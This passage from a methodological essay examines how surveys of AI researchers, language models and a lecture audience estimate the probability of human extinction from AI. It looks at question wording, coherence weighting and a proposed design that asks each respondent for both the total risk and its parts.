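Collins and colleagues think coherence helps either because it identifies people who know the answer, as some students knew who first walked on the moon, or because people can calculate the answer from statistics they have been given. Neither reason applies to extinction from AI, because nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe and researchers have no agreed statistics from which to calculate the risk.

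Weighting by coherence could even favour the least thoughtful respondents. Someone who answers 0% to both questions is coherent, as is someone who answers 50% to both because they have no idea. Both would count for more than someone who had thought hard about the subject and answered 5% for any cause and 6% for loss of control. In other experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, four people in total answered 50% to every question, and the strictest weighting sometimes made the group's estimates less accurate by relying on them.

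Researchers can't check whether this happens with forecasts of extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the answers. If it doesn't, the any-cause question has no deadline, so "no" can never be confirmed. The 100-year question has a deadline, but even in 2123 it would provide only one outcome, whereas the business students' forecasts covered hundreds of events.

Analysts can't measure how coherent an ESPAI respondent is across the explicit questions, because each person answered only one. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* extends the adjustment to experts who skip some questions, but the extended method can't determine how a particular person would have answered the missing questions.

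### Later studies that used one wording

Two studies from 2026 used the any-cause question from ESPAI and did not test the other versions. Kauk put it to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%.

The models' estimates are higher than the researchers' by some comparisons but not by others. The models' median is twice the researchers' median for any cause, but their mean of 10.2% is well below the researchers' 16.2%. The models' median equals the researchers' median for loss of control, so changing the wording changes the median as much as replacing the researchers with language models.

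Kauk kept ESPAI's wording, but the same message also described four possible causes, with examples such as engineered pathogens, and asked which was most likely. Unlike the ESPAI respondents, the models were given this list of dangers before they answered. If support theory applies to models, the list may have raised the probabilities they gave.

The models chose loss of control as the cause in 88% of their answers. A model could choose it while attributing only 40% of the risk to it and 20% to each of the other causes, so 88% isn't the share of the risk that the models attributed to loss of control. Asking them the loss-of-control question as well would show whether their answers are also reversed. Kauk suggests varying the wording in future, which would be cheap because all 3,330 requests cost about $35. Researchers could also put every version to the same model in separate conversations,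 so that no answer influenced the next. The models might still produce a reversal by repeating the published surveys, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources.

The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Audience members answered the any-cause question before and after Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

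Kestin and Soares changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and by offering seven ranges instead of a blank space. The audience saw the same version before and after the lecture, so the changes don't affect that comparison. But they do complicate the comparison with ESPAI, where the mean was 16.2%, against 50.5% for the audience before the lecture. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so its members were probably more worried to begin with. The gap between ESPAI's own wordings is far too small to explain the difference, but nobody has measured the effect of the added assumption or of the ranges.

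### Asking the same person both questions

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking each respondent for the total first and then for its parts. Someone who answers 10% to the any-cause question would next divide those 10 percentage points among loss of control, deliberate misuse and everything else, and then between the next 100 years and later. The survey would show the figures and let the respondent change any of them, including the total. A respondent who thought loss of control alone had a 15% chance would notice the conflict and could resolve it, so an analyst would not have to guess.

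It would also let the analyst make each person's answers consistent before averaging them, which can change the result. Suppose one researcher gives 20% for any cause and 10% for loss of control, while another gives 10% and 26%. The averages are 15% and 18%, and adjusting them to be consistent gives 16.5% for both, which leaves nothing for other causes. If the analyst first adjusts the second researcher's answers to 18% and 18%, the averages are 19% and 14%, which leaves 5% for other causes.

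People tend to divide a total too evenly among the categories a survey lists, so under this design the choice of categories would affect the loss-of-control figure. Requiring the parts to add up would also make everyone's answers consistent, including those of people with no real opinion. The survey should therefore keep each person's first answers as well as the revised ones, ideally with the two questions far apart. Researchers could then see how many people are inconsistent at first and which number they change when they notice.

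Some surveys have used parts of this design. Clarke and colleagues asked the same people to estimate the total risk and the likelihood of each scenario if a catastrophe occurred, and Tetlock and colleagues asked each forecaster about several periods. Karger and colleagues' 2022 tournament gave people the most time to reconsider. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, explaining their reasoning to one another and updating their forecasts.

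The tournament's answers about nested events were in the right order, with the broader event given the higher probability. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. This is an easy test because extinction is obviously a much narrower event than catastrophe. It is harder to distinguish the risk from loss of control of AI from the risk from AI of any cause, and no published survey of AI researchers seems to have asked the same people about both and then let them revise their answers.
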